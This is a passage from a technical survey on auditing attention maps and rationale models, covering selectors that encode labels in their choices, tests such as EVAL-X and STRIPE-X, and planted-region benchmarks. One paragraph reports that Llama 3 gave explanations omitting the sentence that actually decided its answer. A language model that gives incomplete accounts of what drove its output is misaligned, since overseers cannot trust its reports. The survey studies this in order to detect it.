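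The estimator is trained only on examples where the model's final answer was correct, so that it learns the attention patterns of successful reasoning. Auditors are often more interested in wrong answers, where those patterns may not hold. Before using the maps to explain a mistake, it would be sensible to remove input regions for a sample of wrong answers and compare the measured effects with the estimator's predictions.

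## Testing whether a hard selection shows the evidence or encodes the answer

A hard selection seems to need none of these experiments. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) argues that if a predictor receives only a snippet of a text, the snippet is a faithful explanation of its output, however complex the predictor is, because no other text was available to it. This is correct as long as the selection acts on the raw input and the input reaches the predictor by no other path.

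But the argument covers only the predictor. It doesn't explain why the selector, which has usually read the whole input, chose a particular region. If a selector picks the wolf's head only when there is snow behind the animal, the snow has influenced the label even though no snow pixel reached the predictor. The choice of region can also carry information beyond the region's contents, as Jacovi and Goldberg worried. In the extreme case, called encoding, the predictor can get the answer from the choice alone.

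### How much information a choice can carry

A choice among L regions can carry at most log₂ L bits. Xu and colleagues' captioner has 196 regions, so one choice can carry up to log₂ 196 = 7.6 bits, while identifying one of ten equally likely classes takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. A selector that has already computed the class could encode it by reserving 19 regions for each class and choosing any of the 19 assigned to the right one. Often, at least one of those 19 would also look like a sensible choice.

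Naming one of 1,000 classes takes 10.0 bits, which is more than one pick can carry, but two picks in order can carry 15.2. Choosing any 14 words from a 145-word review can carry far more, about 63 bits. If the 14 words have to form one unbroken phrase, there are only 132 possible choices, which can carry 7.0 bits. That is still seven times what a positive or negative verdict requires.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training can favour such codes. In their setup, a selector and a predictor learn together, with a penalty on the number of features selected. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best possible solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input and encodes the class in its choice of feature, which the predictor then decodes. In general,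 the number of features needed is the smallest J that gives at least as many ways to select up to J features as there are classes. With 1,000 classes and 196 patches, there are only 197 ways to select up to one patch but over 19,000 ways to select up to two, so J is 2.

These are upper limits, because the predictor has to be able to tell one choice from another. It can do this easily if the model passes on a region's coordinates or leaves the region in its original place on a blanked-out input. If the predictor receives only the region's content, the selector can still encode the answer through the content it picks, for example by selecting a full stop for one class and a comma for the other.

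*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a selector that picks the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The predictor only has to check which position is filled. On a negative review that reads "The ending is awful", the selector picks "awful", and the selection looks like a perfect explanation. On "The ending is awful throughout", it picks "throughout", and the predictor gives the same output.

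An auditor can detect the code by changing the word and its position separately. The table compares this predictor with one that uses the word and ignores its position.

| What the predictor receives | Output if it relies on position | Output if it relies on the word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "awful" in last place | Negative | Negative |
| "superb" in last place | Negative | Positive |
| "The" in first place | Positive | Undecided |

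The check from the earlier inventory of paths, which holds the selection fixed and replaces everything else with noise, would not detect a problem here, because the unselected words are excluded and the output stays the same. Measuring sufficiency on this predictor would not help either, because the selected word is enough to reproduce the output.

### Soft attention can encode too

Soft weights can carry even more information than a hard choice, because they vary continuously. Bai and colleagues tested whether models learn to use this capacity in ordinary training. They trained soft-attention classifiers on IMDb film reviews. The part that computes the weights read the whole review, but it could put weight on only nine items: the first five words and four added tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". The added tokens appeared in every review, so they carried no information about any particular review.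 A later stage combined the weighted items, either by simple pooling or with a network that takes their positions into account.

If attention only marked evidence, the added tokens would get little weight, and about the same amount in both classes. With pooling, they got 68.3% of the weight in positive reviews and 93.5% in negative ones, on the training set and averaged over ten runs. In positive reviews, almost all of this weight was on "A", while in negative ones it was split among "B", "C" and "D". The model was using the four tokens to encode the label. It probably used "A" for positive reviews because that token's fixed embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad".

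In this experiment, encoding the answer was an unusually easy way to fit the training data, because the first five words of a review rarely determine its verdict but the attention layer had access to the whole review. The result shows that ordinary training can produce such a code, but not how often it does so when attention can select any word.

Bai and colleagues give a causal explanation of the problem. The later stage learns from pairs of a review and a set of weights, and the weights depend on the review. Bai and colleagues compare this to a study that finds uranium miners live as long as other people and concludes that mining is harmless, overlooking that stronger people tend to become miners. Similarly, a meaningless token can seem to indicate a positive review because the attention layer highlights it in positive reviews. A randomised trial solves the problem for mining by assigning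 people to the job at random, and the equivalent for attention is to randomly assign the masks (the weights or selections applied to the input).

Their first remedy therefore trains the later stage on random masks, freezes it, and then trains the attention layer. The frozen stage was never trained on masks that depend on the label, so it could not learn a code. The second remedy keeps the learned masks but multiplies each example's loss by P(y) / P(y | m), where y is the label and m is the mask. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of those with a certain mask are positive. For reviews with that mask, the loss is multiplied by 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 if they are positive and by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 if they are negative. Both classes then count equally, so the mask no longer predicts the label. This fails if a mask occurs in only one class, because there are no examples from the other class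 to weight more heavily.

The table shows the share of attention on the four added tokens.

| Later stage | Reviews | Ordinary training | Random masks first | Reweighted examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooling | Positive | 68.3% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Pooling | Negative | 93.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| Uses positions | Positive | 17.0% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| Uses positions | Negative | 85.2% | 15.7% | 20.8% |

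The difference between the classes in the weight on these tokens matters more for encoding the answer than the total weight. Reweighting nearly removes that difference, even where it slightly increases the total. Random masks lower the total considerably but leave a difference between the classes. With pooling, for example, "C" still got 20.2% of the weight in negative reviews and 2.3% in positive ones.

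Bai and colleagues also applied the remedies to L2X, a hard selector that explains another model's output by picking a fixed number of words or pixels. They gave the selector the model's output as an additional input, which makes it very easy to encode the answer. They passed only the selected parts to the original model, which had never trained with the selector and so couldn't have learned its code. Without the remedies, the original model reproduced its own output in 48.8% of cases on IMDb, about what guessing would achieve. Pretraining on random masks raised this to 97.1%, and reweighting, the alternative remedy, raised it to 94.3%.

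On images of the digits 3 and 8, however, random masks lowered the figure from 94.9% to 66.3%, while reweighting raised it to 99.8%. Bai and colleagues suggest that a few random words often reveal whether a review is positive, but a few random pixels rarely reveal which digit an image shows. There are also far too many possible masks for the later stage to learn about them all.

### Three ways to train a rationale model

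In research on text, the selected words are called a *rationale*. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector that marks each word of a text as in or out and a predictor that receives only the marked words. The predictor reads the original words and not the selector's internal features, so "good" doesn't bring a hidden "not" with it. No one tells the model which words to pick. It learns by minimising

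prediction error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

A five-word phrase from the middle of a text has a penalty of 5λ₁ + 2λ₂, while five scattered words have a penalty of 5λ₁ + 10λ₂, so the model tends to pick short, readable phrases. The predictor learns by backpropagation from sampled selections, and the selector learns with a REINFORCE-type rule.

Lei and colleagues used beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words fell in the right sentences, compared with 80.6% for a soft-attention model. For smell, it was 95.1% compared with 88.4%, and for mouthfeel, 80.2% compared with 65.3%. According to a survey, *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the method performed about as well as a model given the full text while mostly using no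 more than 30% of it. The selections are short, useful and in the right place, but their location can't show whether the predictor relied on the words' meaning or on the fact that the selector had picked them.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) replaced the random draw that keeps or drops each word with a relaxation that can still produce exact zeros and ones, so backpropagation can train the selector too, without REINFORCE. Jain and colleagues object that this complicates training in another way, because such methods tend to set the embeddings of unselected words to zero, which may disrupt a transformer.

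Their own method, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. A first model learns the task from full texts and gives every word an importance score, for example its attention weight.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a selection, either the k highest-scoring words or the k-word phrase with the highest total. It can also be a trained model that imitates such selections.
3. A new classifier learns the task from the selected text alone.

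The scores don't have to explain the first model faithfully, since the guarantee applies only to the new classifier. Jain and colleagues report that this approach performs better than joint training and is easier to do.

The unselected words never reach the predictor directly in any of the three methods, but the methods differ in which other problems they remove.

| Method | Noisy sampled rewards | Selector can adapt to the predictor | Choice can reveal the label |
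| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lei and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bastings and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jain and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

Separate training, as in FRESH, helps because the classifier's errors never reach the selector, so the two can't develop a code together. But the classifier still learns from selections made by a model that has read the full text, and those selections can encode the answer. If that model happens to highlight a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones, the classifier can learn to predict the sentiment from the punctuation.

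### Correlations that the selector creates

The full stop comes from a real example in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025). A model trained using Lei and colleagues' method selected only a full stop from a long beer review, then correctly predicted that the review was positive about the beer's appearance. Liu, Niu and colleagues chose the example for effect, but it illustrates their main point that a selector can create a misleading correlation in data that didn't contain one.

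Suppose every review contains a full stop, so its presence doesn't help predict whether the review is positive. If the selector picks a full stop in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, and the two classes are equally common, then 80% of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to associate a full stop with a positive label. The selector then gets a lower loss for picking one in positive reviews, so it does this more often, and the full stop becomes a more reliable code for the label. Checking the dataset for misleading cues would not reveal the problem, because the correlation exists only in the selected text.

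Liu and colleagues tested how much a predictor can learn from meaningless selections. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review without rewarding it for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to the accuracy of one trained on the full texts. The predictor trained on full texts got only about 58% right when given the same fragments, so the fragments contained little of the usual evidence.

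This experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because the first predictor did poorly on new reviews. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on trivial patterns. A stable code between selector and predictor should also work on new reviews, so much of the 95% training accuracy may have come from memorisation. The experiment still shows that high training accuracy is not evidence that a rationale is meaningful.

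Liu and colleagues' second test checks for a code more directly. They train an attacker, a second selector that looks for a fragment of each review that makes the predictor give the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. They report a very high success rate against the standard model on three sets of beer reviews. An auditor should still read the fragments before concluding that the predictor uses a code, because a mixed review contains both praise and criticism, and the attacker can succeed by picking whichever goes against the overall verdict.

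The attack also leads to a remedy, which is to train the predictor to output 50/50 on whatever the attacker picks. Attack success then fell to around 50%, though the test used the same kind of attacker as the training. Agreement between the rationales and human markings improved in all nine beer settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points, although each result comes from a single training run. The hotel review results show that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the selection. For service, the standard model was right 97.5% of the time but scored only 33.5 out of 100 on agreement, while the remedy raised agreement to 47.1 with accuracy at 97.0%.

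### A predictor trained on random subsets

An independent predictor can test for encoding without changing the model under audit. In their version, EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues train a new predictor on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether to keep or hide each feature. The pattern of hidden features is therefore unrelated to the label, and the predictor has to learn from the visible features. They then give it the selections from the model under audit. If the model's own predictor is accurate on these selections but the independent one isn't, this suggests that the choice of features encoded the answer.

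Training the new predictor on the selections themselves, as FRESH does, would not work as a test, because the new predictor could learn the same code.

The table gives results for classifying handwritten digits. A classifier that receives the whole image is right 97.8% of the time. In the first three methods, the selector and predictor learn together.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the independent predictor |
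| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified the digit from a single pixel with 96.0% accuracy, but the independent predictor could do no better than always predicting "1". L2X had encoded the digit in the position of the pixel, whose content was nearly useless.

REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' remedy, is much like Bai and colleagues' first remedy. Its selector learns to pick features that work for a predictor trained on random subsets of the features. BASE-X is trained the same way except that its selector and predictor learn together, so it is the fairest comparison for REAL-X. The gap between the two accuracies was 36 points for BASE-X and 7 for REAL-X.

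Jethani and colleagues found similar gaps on chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X was right 75.0% of the time with its own predictor and 54.0% with the independent one, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. The rankings measure plausibility, but they also help show whether a selection encodes the answer, because a doctor, like the independent predictor, has never learned the code.

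The test has an important weakness when selections are small. Keeping each of 784 pixels with probability one half leaves about 392, and almost always between 350 and 434. The independent predictor therefore practically never trains on an input with only one visible pixel, and a low score may partly reflect how unfamiliar such an input is. For L2X, the conclusion still holds because one pixel can't identify a digit. In less obvious cases, an auditor should train the independent predictor on random subsets of about the same size as the model's selections.

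Jethani and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. The independent predictor scored slightly lower than the separate models but ranked the methods being compared in the same order. This result is reassuring for small inputs, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable for inputs of 784 pixels.

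The test can miss a failure that occurs in the same artificial data. In these datasets, one feature determines which of the others affect the label. Jethani and colleagues call this a *control-flow* feature and give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and then select only the heart scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer from this choice whether troponin is abnormal, so the explanation omits troponin even though the selector used it.

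Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training with a penalty on the number of features favors solutions that omit the control-flow feature. In one of their three datasets, L2X selected that feature in only 24.3% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it. But L2X's accuracy was 67.1% with its own predictor and 68.4% with the independent one, so an auditor who compared only those two numbers would miss the omission.

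### A definition of encoding and a score for it

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both the one-pixel code and the missing troponin value. A selection encodes if, once the content of the selected regions is known, the fact that the selector chose them says something more about the label:

P(label | content, and the selector chose these regions) ≠ P(label | content)

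In the first-word example, a review that begins with "The" might have a 0.5 probability of being positive. If the selector chose "The", that probability rises to 1. The selection encodes the answer because the two probabilities differ. A selector that picks the same region every time can't encode the answer, because its choice never varies.

Puli and colleagues illustrate the subtler case with three coin flips, a, b and c. The label matches a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and matches b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. A selector that can show only one coin shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. It always shows the coin that the label is likely to match, but it hides c, which determined the choice. If it shows a = 1, that value alone gives label 1 a probability of 0.70, because the label depends on a only half the time. Knowing that the selector chose a implies that c is 1 and raises the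 probability to 0.90, so the selection encodes information about the label beyond the value of a.

Tests that remove the selected regions can't detect this. When c is 1 and the auditor removes a, the remaining coins contain no information about the label, so the explanation looks complete. Puli and colleagues show that ROAR, the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, gives this selection a perfect score for that reason. They say the same of a score they call FRESH, which measures how well the label can be predicted from the unselected text. In Jain and colleagues' FRESH method, the classifier learns from the selected text instead.

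The random-subset predictor does somewhat better. Its score is the average log-probability it gives to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. Puli and colleagues prove that the selection with the best possible score never encodes. In the coin example, that selection shows c along with the relevant coin and scores −0.33. If the selector can show only one coin, it can't make that selection, and the encoding selector's −0.44 beats both always showing a (−0.61) and always showing c (−0.69). An encoding selection can therefore score best whenever the number of regions is tightly limited, as is normal for hard attention.

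To fix this, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = random-subset score − α × (information about the label in the choice, given the content)

The last term is a conditional mutual information, which is zero if and only if the selection doesn't encode. For the encoding selector in the coin example, it is 0.102. Puli and colleagues set α to 20, so this selector's score is −0.44 − 20 × 0.102 = −2.48. The selectors that always show the same coin keep their scores because their penalty is zero. A selection that doesn't encode can't score lower than the negative entropy of the labels, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

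They tested the score on images with four patches, two of them plain colours and two photographs of cats or dogs. The colour determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower animal.

| Selection | Random-subset score | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour and the relevant animal | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Relevant animal without the colour | −0.41 | −0.87 |
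| Patch that best supports the likely label | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Patch whose position stands for the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

The last three selections encode the answer, and only STRIPE-X ranks all of them below the two that don't. In the fourth row, the selector infers the likely label from the whole image and then picks the patch that best supports it, even if the label came from other parts of the image. For example, a wolf classifier could decide on "wolf" from the snow and then select the most wolf-like patch of fur, which would look like good evidence even though it was chosen after the decision.

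Puli and colleagues also ran REAL-X on these images, limiting it to one patch. Its selections matched the third row on the entire dataset, so a method designed to prevent encoding still left out the colour. On simulated data with a similar structure, its selections matched this kind of encoding on at least 80% of inputs. Training against a random-subset predictor stops a selector from signalling the label by choosing an irrelevant pixel, but the selector can still omit the feature that determined which region it chose if the limit leaves no room for that feature.

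Explanations written by language models can have the same problem. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The researchers asked the model for the sentiment about the film and all the words it had based its answer on. In over 70% of cases, it gave the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. STRIPE-X was −2.78, far below the −0.69 threshold.

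The score has some practical limits:

- It requires two estimates, one of the label given any subset of the input and one of the selector's choice given the selected content. Errors in the second are multiplied by α.
- Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough α separates any encoding selection from any that doesn't encode, but how large it has to be depends on the pair. They chose 20 because it worked on examples where they knew the answer. With that value, a slight leak of 0.005 would cost only 0.1 points and could easily go unnoticed.
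- The result depends on whether "label" means the recorded label or the model's own output. For an audit of a model, it should be the model's output.

A poor score shows that the choice carried information beyond the content, which is true to some extent of many selectors that adapt to the input. It doesn't prove that the predictor used that information. To test whether it did, an auditor can hold the selected position fixed and change its content, as in the "awful" and "superb" example.

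### Selectors that read only what they have shown

A selector can encode the answer only if it has access to information that the map doesn't show, so a design can prevent encoding by withholding that information. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) does this with a method called SUWR, which selects features one at a time. Each choice can depend only on the features already selected.

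The 2014 Recurrent Attention Model has the same property, because its locations depend only on earlier glimpses and random draws. If you have the full contents of every glimpse, in order, the locations tell you nothing more about the label, so the sequence doesn't encode the answer under Puli and colleagues' definition. This holds only if the map shows everything each glimpse contained, including any wide, blurry patches.

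Saccader and iFAM don't have this protection because their selectors process the whole image, and AdaptiveNN's choices can reflect anything visible in its initial low-resolution view. But a selector without such an overview has to search, so an auditor should expect its map to include glimpses that turned out to be useless.

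## Comparing soft and hard attention when the relevant region is known

If a classifier attends to a wolf's head in an ordinary photograph, nobody can say for certain that the head should have determined the label. This makes it hard to tell whether soft or hard attention finds the right region more often. Some researchers therefore build inputs in which exactly one region determines the label, train a model on the labels alone, and then check whether it attends to that region.

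### Planting the relevant region

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, first tried to score attention on real photographs. They trained a captioner like Xu and colleagues'. Whenever its caption named an object, they computed the cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match) between the attention map and the box that people had drawn around the object. The average was 0.54, compared with 0.24 for maps with 20 random cells lit.

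Part of this gap comes from the measure, which favours spread-out maps. A completely even map would score 0.5 for a box that covers a quarter of the image. Lighting only the 20 brightest cells of each map made the comparison fairer and gave an average of 0.43. The captioner's attention tended to fall on the right object, but this doesn't establish that the object alone determined the word.

Each image in the experiment is a mosaic of nine pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. One picture, the planted region, shows a car, a plane or a bird and determines the label. It can be in any of the nine positions. The other eight pictures are chosen at random from the remaining seven classes, such as frogs and trucks. The selector assigns a weight to each picture, and the predictor receives either the weighted average of all nine (soft attention) or only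 the picture with the highest weight (hard attention).

This design avoids two problems with real attention maps. The other eight pictures have no connection to the label, so the model can't use a second cue like the snow behind the wolf. The networks also process each picture separately before attention combines them, so one region's features can't contain information from another region. Pandey and colleagues count attention as correctly focused on a mosaic if the planted region gets the highest weight.

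### Accurate models that attend to the wrong region

Pandey and colleagues found three ways in which a soft-attention model can be fully accurate and still attend to the wrong region. They used points on a plane instead of pictures so they could plot everything the model learned.

In one case with three classes and nine regions, the trained selector scores the planted region higher than the others for classes 1 and 3 but lower for class 2. The table gives a worked example with invented scores of 3, −3 and 3 for the planted region and 0 for every other region.

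| Correct label | Weight on the planted region | Weight on each other region | What the predictor receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class 1 | 0.72 | 0.04 | Mostly the planted region |
| Class 2 | 0.01 | 0.12 | Almost an even blend of irrelevant regions |
| Class 3 | 0.72 | 0.04 | Mostly the planted region |

Only class 2 produces a blend made almost entirely of irrelevant regions, so the predictor can output class 2 whenever it finds no sign of class 1 or 3. This gives 100% accuracy, but the focus is correct for only two of the three equally common classes, or about 67% of inputs. A selector of the same simple kind could have focused correctly for all three classes, but training didn't find it. Once every label is correct, little error remains to push the selector towards the correct focus.

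A selector can also be too simple for its task. In another example, no straight line separates the relevant points from the irrelevant ones, so a linear selector can't always focus correctly. The trained predictor compensated for the selector's errors, and the model again reached 100% accuracy with about 67% correct focus.

The remaining failure comes from a predictor that is too capable. It can classify an even average of all nine regions, so it learns the task before the selector learns anything useful. In one six-class example, the selector ended up favouring irrelevant regions for three classes. An auditor can check for this problem by retraining with equal weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did.

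These failures aren't inevitable. *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models* (2021) proves that in a simple text task with a linear classifier, training converges to attending to the words that determine the label. The results may differ because the words' representations change during training in that proof, while the points in the three examples stay fixed.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, most of them averaged over three runs. The model blends or selects either the pictures or features the selector computes from them.

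| Attention | Accuracy, pictures | Correct focus, pictures | Accuracy, features | Correct focus, features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft, softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Soft, with a penalty on spread-out weights | 94.8% | 80.0% | 95.4% | 83.6% |
| Soft, sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Soft, spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| Hard | 92.1% | 87.6% | 74.5% | 86.5% |

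With ordinary soft attention over pictures, the model chose the right label 15 percentage points more often than it gave the most attention to the relevant region. So in at least 15% of mosaics, it chose the right label while giving the most attention to an irrelevant region.

Making the weights more concentrated does not reliably improve focus. The penalty concentrated them, but focus hardly improved for pictures and got worse for features. Sparsemax, which sets many weights to zero, helped only with pictures. Spherical softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the square of its score, was the most consistent method, even though its weights were slightly more spread out than softmax's, as measured by entropy.

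On pictures, hard attention focused better than ordinary soft attention but was somewhat less accurate. Its accuracy was still 4.5 points higher than its rate of correct focus, although its predictor received only the chosen picture. So in at least 4.5% of mosaics, the predictor gave the right label after receiving a picture unrelated to that label. Some of these must be lucky guesses, but a hard model can use a default answer too. If the selector usually fails to choose planes, receiving a picture of a frog is evidence that the label is "plane", which is a form of encoding.

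Pandey and colleagues also compared the two on artificial points, and report 97.3% accuracy and 12.1% correct focus for hard attention. They conclude that hard attention is a poor choice for most practical applications. But these two figures can't both be right if the model works as the paper describes. When the selector picks an irrelevant region, the predictor's answer depends only on the highest-scoring irrelevant region, which has no connection to the label. With three equally common labels, such answers can be right in at most a third of all mosaics, so accuracy can't exceed 12.1 + 33.3 = 45.4%. The CIFAR-10 results don't have this inconsistency and are better evidence.

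### Four training methods with the same compute time

Vashisht and Ramaswamy compared soft attention, hard attention, marginal-likelihood training and a hybrid that switches from soft to hard attention. They gave each method the same compute time. Their main measure is a joint score, the share of inputs on which the weight on the relevant region and the predicted probability of the correct class both exceed 0.8.

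The comparison used mosaics of 5 or 20 pictures and two datasets without planted regions, HateXplain and COCO. HateXplain contains posts that the model has to classify as hate speech, offensive or normal, and people have marked the words that justify each label. Focus is the total attention weight on those words. For COCO, the captioning dataset, focus is the overlap between the attention map and the box around an object that the caption names, and the threshold is 0.3 instead of 0.8.

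Each cell gives the joint score followed by accuracy, both in per cent, except that COCO has BLEU-4 in place of accuracy.

| Dataset | Hard | Soft | Hybrid | Marginal likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 5 regions | 37.8 / 63.3 | 37.1 / 75.3 | 59.0 / 76.6 | 62.0 / 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 regions | 1.9 / 42.1 | 23.8 / 65.2 | 38.2 / 66.0 | 47.2 / 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 regions | 13.6 / 46.6 | 79.2 / 83.2 | 83.2 / 80.0 | 77.5 / 79.7 |
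| CIFAR-100, 20 regions | 1.7 / 8.2 | 67.0 / 72.2 | 66.8 / 71.0 | 66.5 / 69.0 |
| HateXplain, standard embeddings | 2.7 / 54.3 | 4.6 / 51.6 | 21.6 / 54.6 | 22.6 / 54.6 |
| HateXplain, self-attention embeddings | 23.4 / 49.8 | 9.2 / 49.6 | 24.6 / 49.0 | 19.2 / 44.7 |
| COCO captions | 11.1 / 10.4 | 23.2 / 20.9 | 24.2 / 20.4 | – |

On CIFAR-10 with five regions, hard and soft attention have almost the same joint score, though hard attention is 12 points less accurate. With 20 regions, hard attention almost never confidently gets both the focus and the label right. Marginal-likelihood training does best in both cases, and the hybrid makes up much of the difference between soft attention and marginal-likelihood training.

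Hard attention clearly beats soft attention only on HateXplain with self-attention embeddings, at 23.4% against 9.2%. This is weak evidence for hard maps because both models classify only about half the posts correctly, and the self-attention layer mixes information from different words before the selector chooses among them. The markings also show what people considered relevant, which may not be the only evidence for the label.

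On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, soft attention does much better than hard attention. A default answer may be less of a problem with more classes, because it can replace correct focus for only one of them. However, the hybrid's reported joint score (83.2%) is higher than its accuracy (80.0%), which is impossible on the same data because an input counts towards the joint score only if it is labelled correctly. Either at least one of these figures is wrong or they come from different data.

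The 2023 hard captioner's BLEU-4 score was 10.4, compared with 25.0 for Xu and colleagues' hard version on the same dataset. The 2023 model was probably undertrained, so its maps are weak evidence of what a well-trained hard captioner would attend to.

The equal compute budget matters because soft attention uses much less compute per input than either marginal-likelihood training or hard attention with a loss summed exactly over all regions. Vashisht and Ramaswamy write the hard loss and its gradients as exact sums and mention that sampling can approximate the loss efficiently, but they don't state which their experiments used. If they sampled, noisy gradients may account for part of hard attention's poor results. If they summed exactly, hard attention used about as much compute per input as marginal-likelihood training, so compute alone can't explain the gap between 1.9% and 47.2%.

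In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, hard attention's lower accuracy doesn't come from sampling noise, because Pandey and colleagues trained the predictor on all nine regions and weighted the loss from each by its attention.

The two studies also use different standards for a correct focus. A weight of 0.7 on the planted region would usually be the highest weight, but it is below the 0.8 threshold. This is probably one reason why soft attention had 79.8% correct focus in one study and a joint score of only 37.1% in the other. The second study's smaller networks and fewer training mosaics may also have contributed.

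### Why soft attention stays undecided and hard attention commits

Vashisht and Ramaswamy plotted each model's focus, meaning its attention weight on the planted region, against its confidence in its prediction. Soft attention usually gave confident predictions, but its focus was often intermediate. Hard attention gave less confident predictions, and its focus was mostly above 0.8 or below 0.2. Marginal-likelihood training produced confident predictions and confident focus.

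To explain this, they fixed the weight on the planted region, trained only the predictor and watched how far the loss fell. Suppose there are three classes and the planted region has a weight of 0.6. In the hard loss, the other 0.4 of the weight falls on irrelevant pictures that appear equally often with every label. The predictor does best on these by giving each class a probability of one third, so the loss can't fall below 0.4 × log 3 = 0.44. For marginal-likelihood training, the limit is −log(0.6 + 0.4/3) = 0.31.

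Soft attention has no such limit, because the predictor can amplify a diluted signal. If the planted region on its own would give the correct class a logit 5 higher than the others, an attention weight of 0.6 reduces that lead to 3 and the probability of the correct class to 0.91. Doubling the value of every predictor parameter raises the lead to 6 and the probability to 0.995 without changing the attention weights. The loss can therefore get close to zero while 40% of the blend still comes from irrelevant regions.

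Vashisht and Ramaswamy measure how strongly each loss pushes the selector to improve by how much the loss falls when the planted region's weight increases slightly. In their simplest setting, where irrelevant regions have no effect on the logits, this decrease follows directly from the formulas. The table assumes three classes and a predictor that gives the planted region's correct class a lead of 5.

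| Weight on the planted region | Soft | Hard | Marginal likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.76 |

Soft attention pushes weight toward the relevant region most strongly when that region has little weight, but the push almost disappears by the time the region's weight reaches 0.8. Hard attention keeps pushing because any weight on an irrelevant region still adds to its loss.

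Hard attention makes it difficult to train a good predictor in the first place. With 20 regions weighted equally at the start, only 5% of the training weight falls on the planted region, and the other 95% trains the predictor to match labels to irrelevant pictures. The predictor therefore learns slowly, and while it is weak, the selector receives only a small push to change. If the correct class has a probability of only 0.45 on the planted region, the push in the hard column is 0.30 instead of 1.09.

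Marginal-likelihood training also runs the predictor on every region, but the predictor learns more from regions where it predicts the label well. Each region's share of the update is wᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ, where wᵢ is the region's weight and pᵢ is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct class from that region. Suppose there are five regions with equal weights of 0.2, and the predictor assigns the correct class a probability of 0.6 from the planted region and one third from each of the others. The planted region's share is then 0.31 instead of 0.20. This share grows as the predictor improves, even before the selector has changed.

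The hard loss also explains why the selector commits to one region. For a given predictor, the loss is a weighted average of the regions' separate losses, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the region with the smallest loss. Early in training, the predictor may give the wrong region the smallest loss. It is then difficult for the selector to shift its weight to another region, because in the simple setting its update is proportional to w(1 − w), where w is the weight on the planted region. This factor is 0.25 when w is 0.5 and only about 0.01 when w is 0.01. A sharp hard map may therefore reflect an early mistake that later training could not correct.

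Training with soft attention first and then switching to hard attention uses each method when its training signal towards the planted region is strongest. Soft training moves the weight towards that region and gives the predictor something to learn from. Hard training then continues moving the weight after the soft signal has weakened. Xu and colleagues also combined the two methods to train their captioner, but they switched between them at random throughout training.

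The hybrid does not always improve on soft attention. On CIFAR-100 with 20 regions, where soft attention already focuses well, the hybrid focuses about as well and is slightly less accurate. The hybrid is most useful for an audit if the finished model reads only its top-weighted region and remains accurate, because the predictor then receives no other content.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove that in their simplest setting, all three original losses lead to the same ideal solution at different speeds. Their experiments therefore show how good the maps are after limited training, but give little evidence about which method would produce the best maps with unlimited time. The networks are also small, and results for models that process each picture separately may not carry over to transformers, which mix regions in every layer.

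### Correct focus is not proof of reliance

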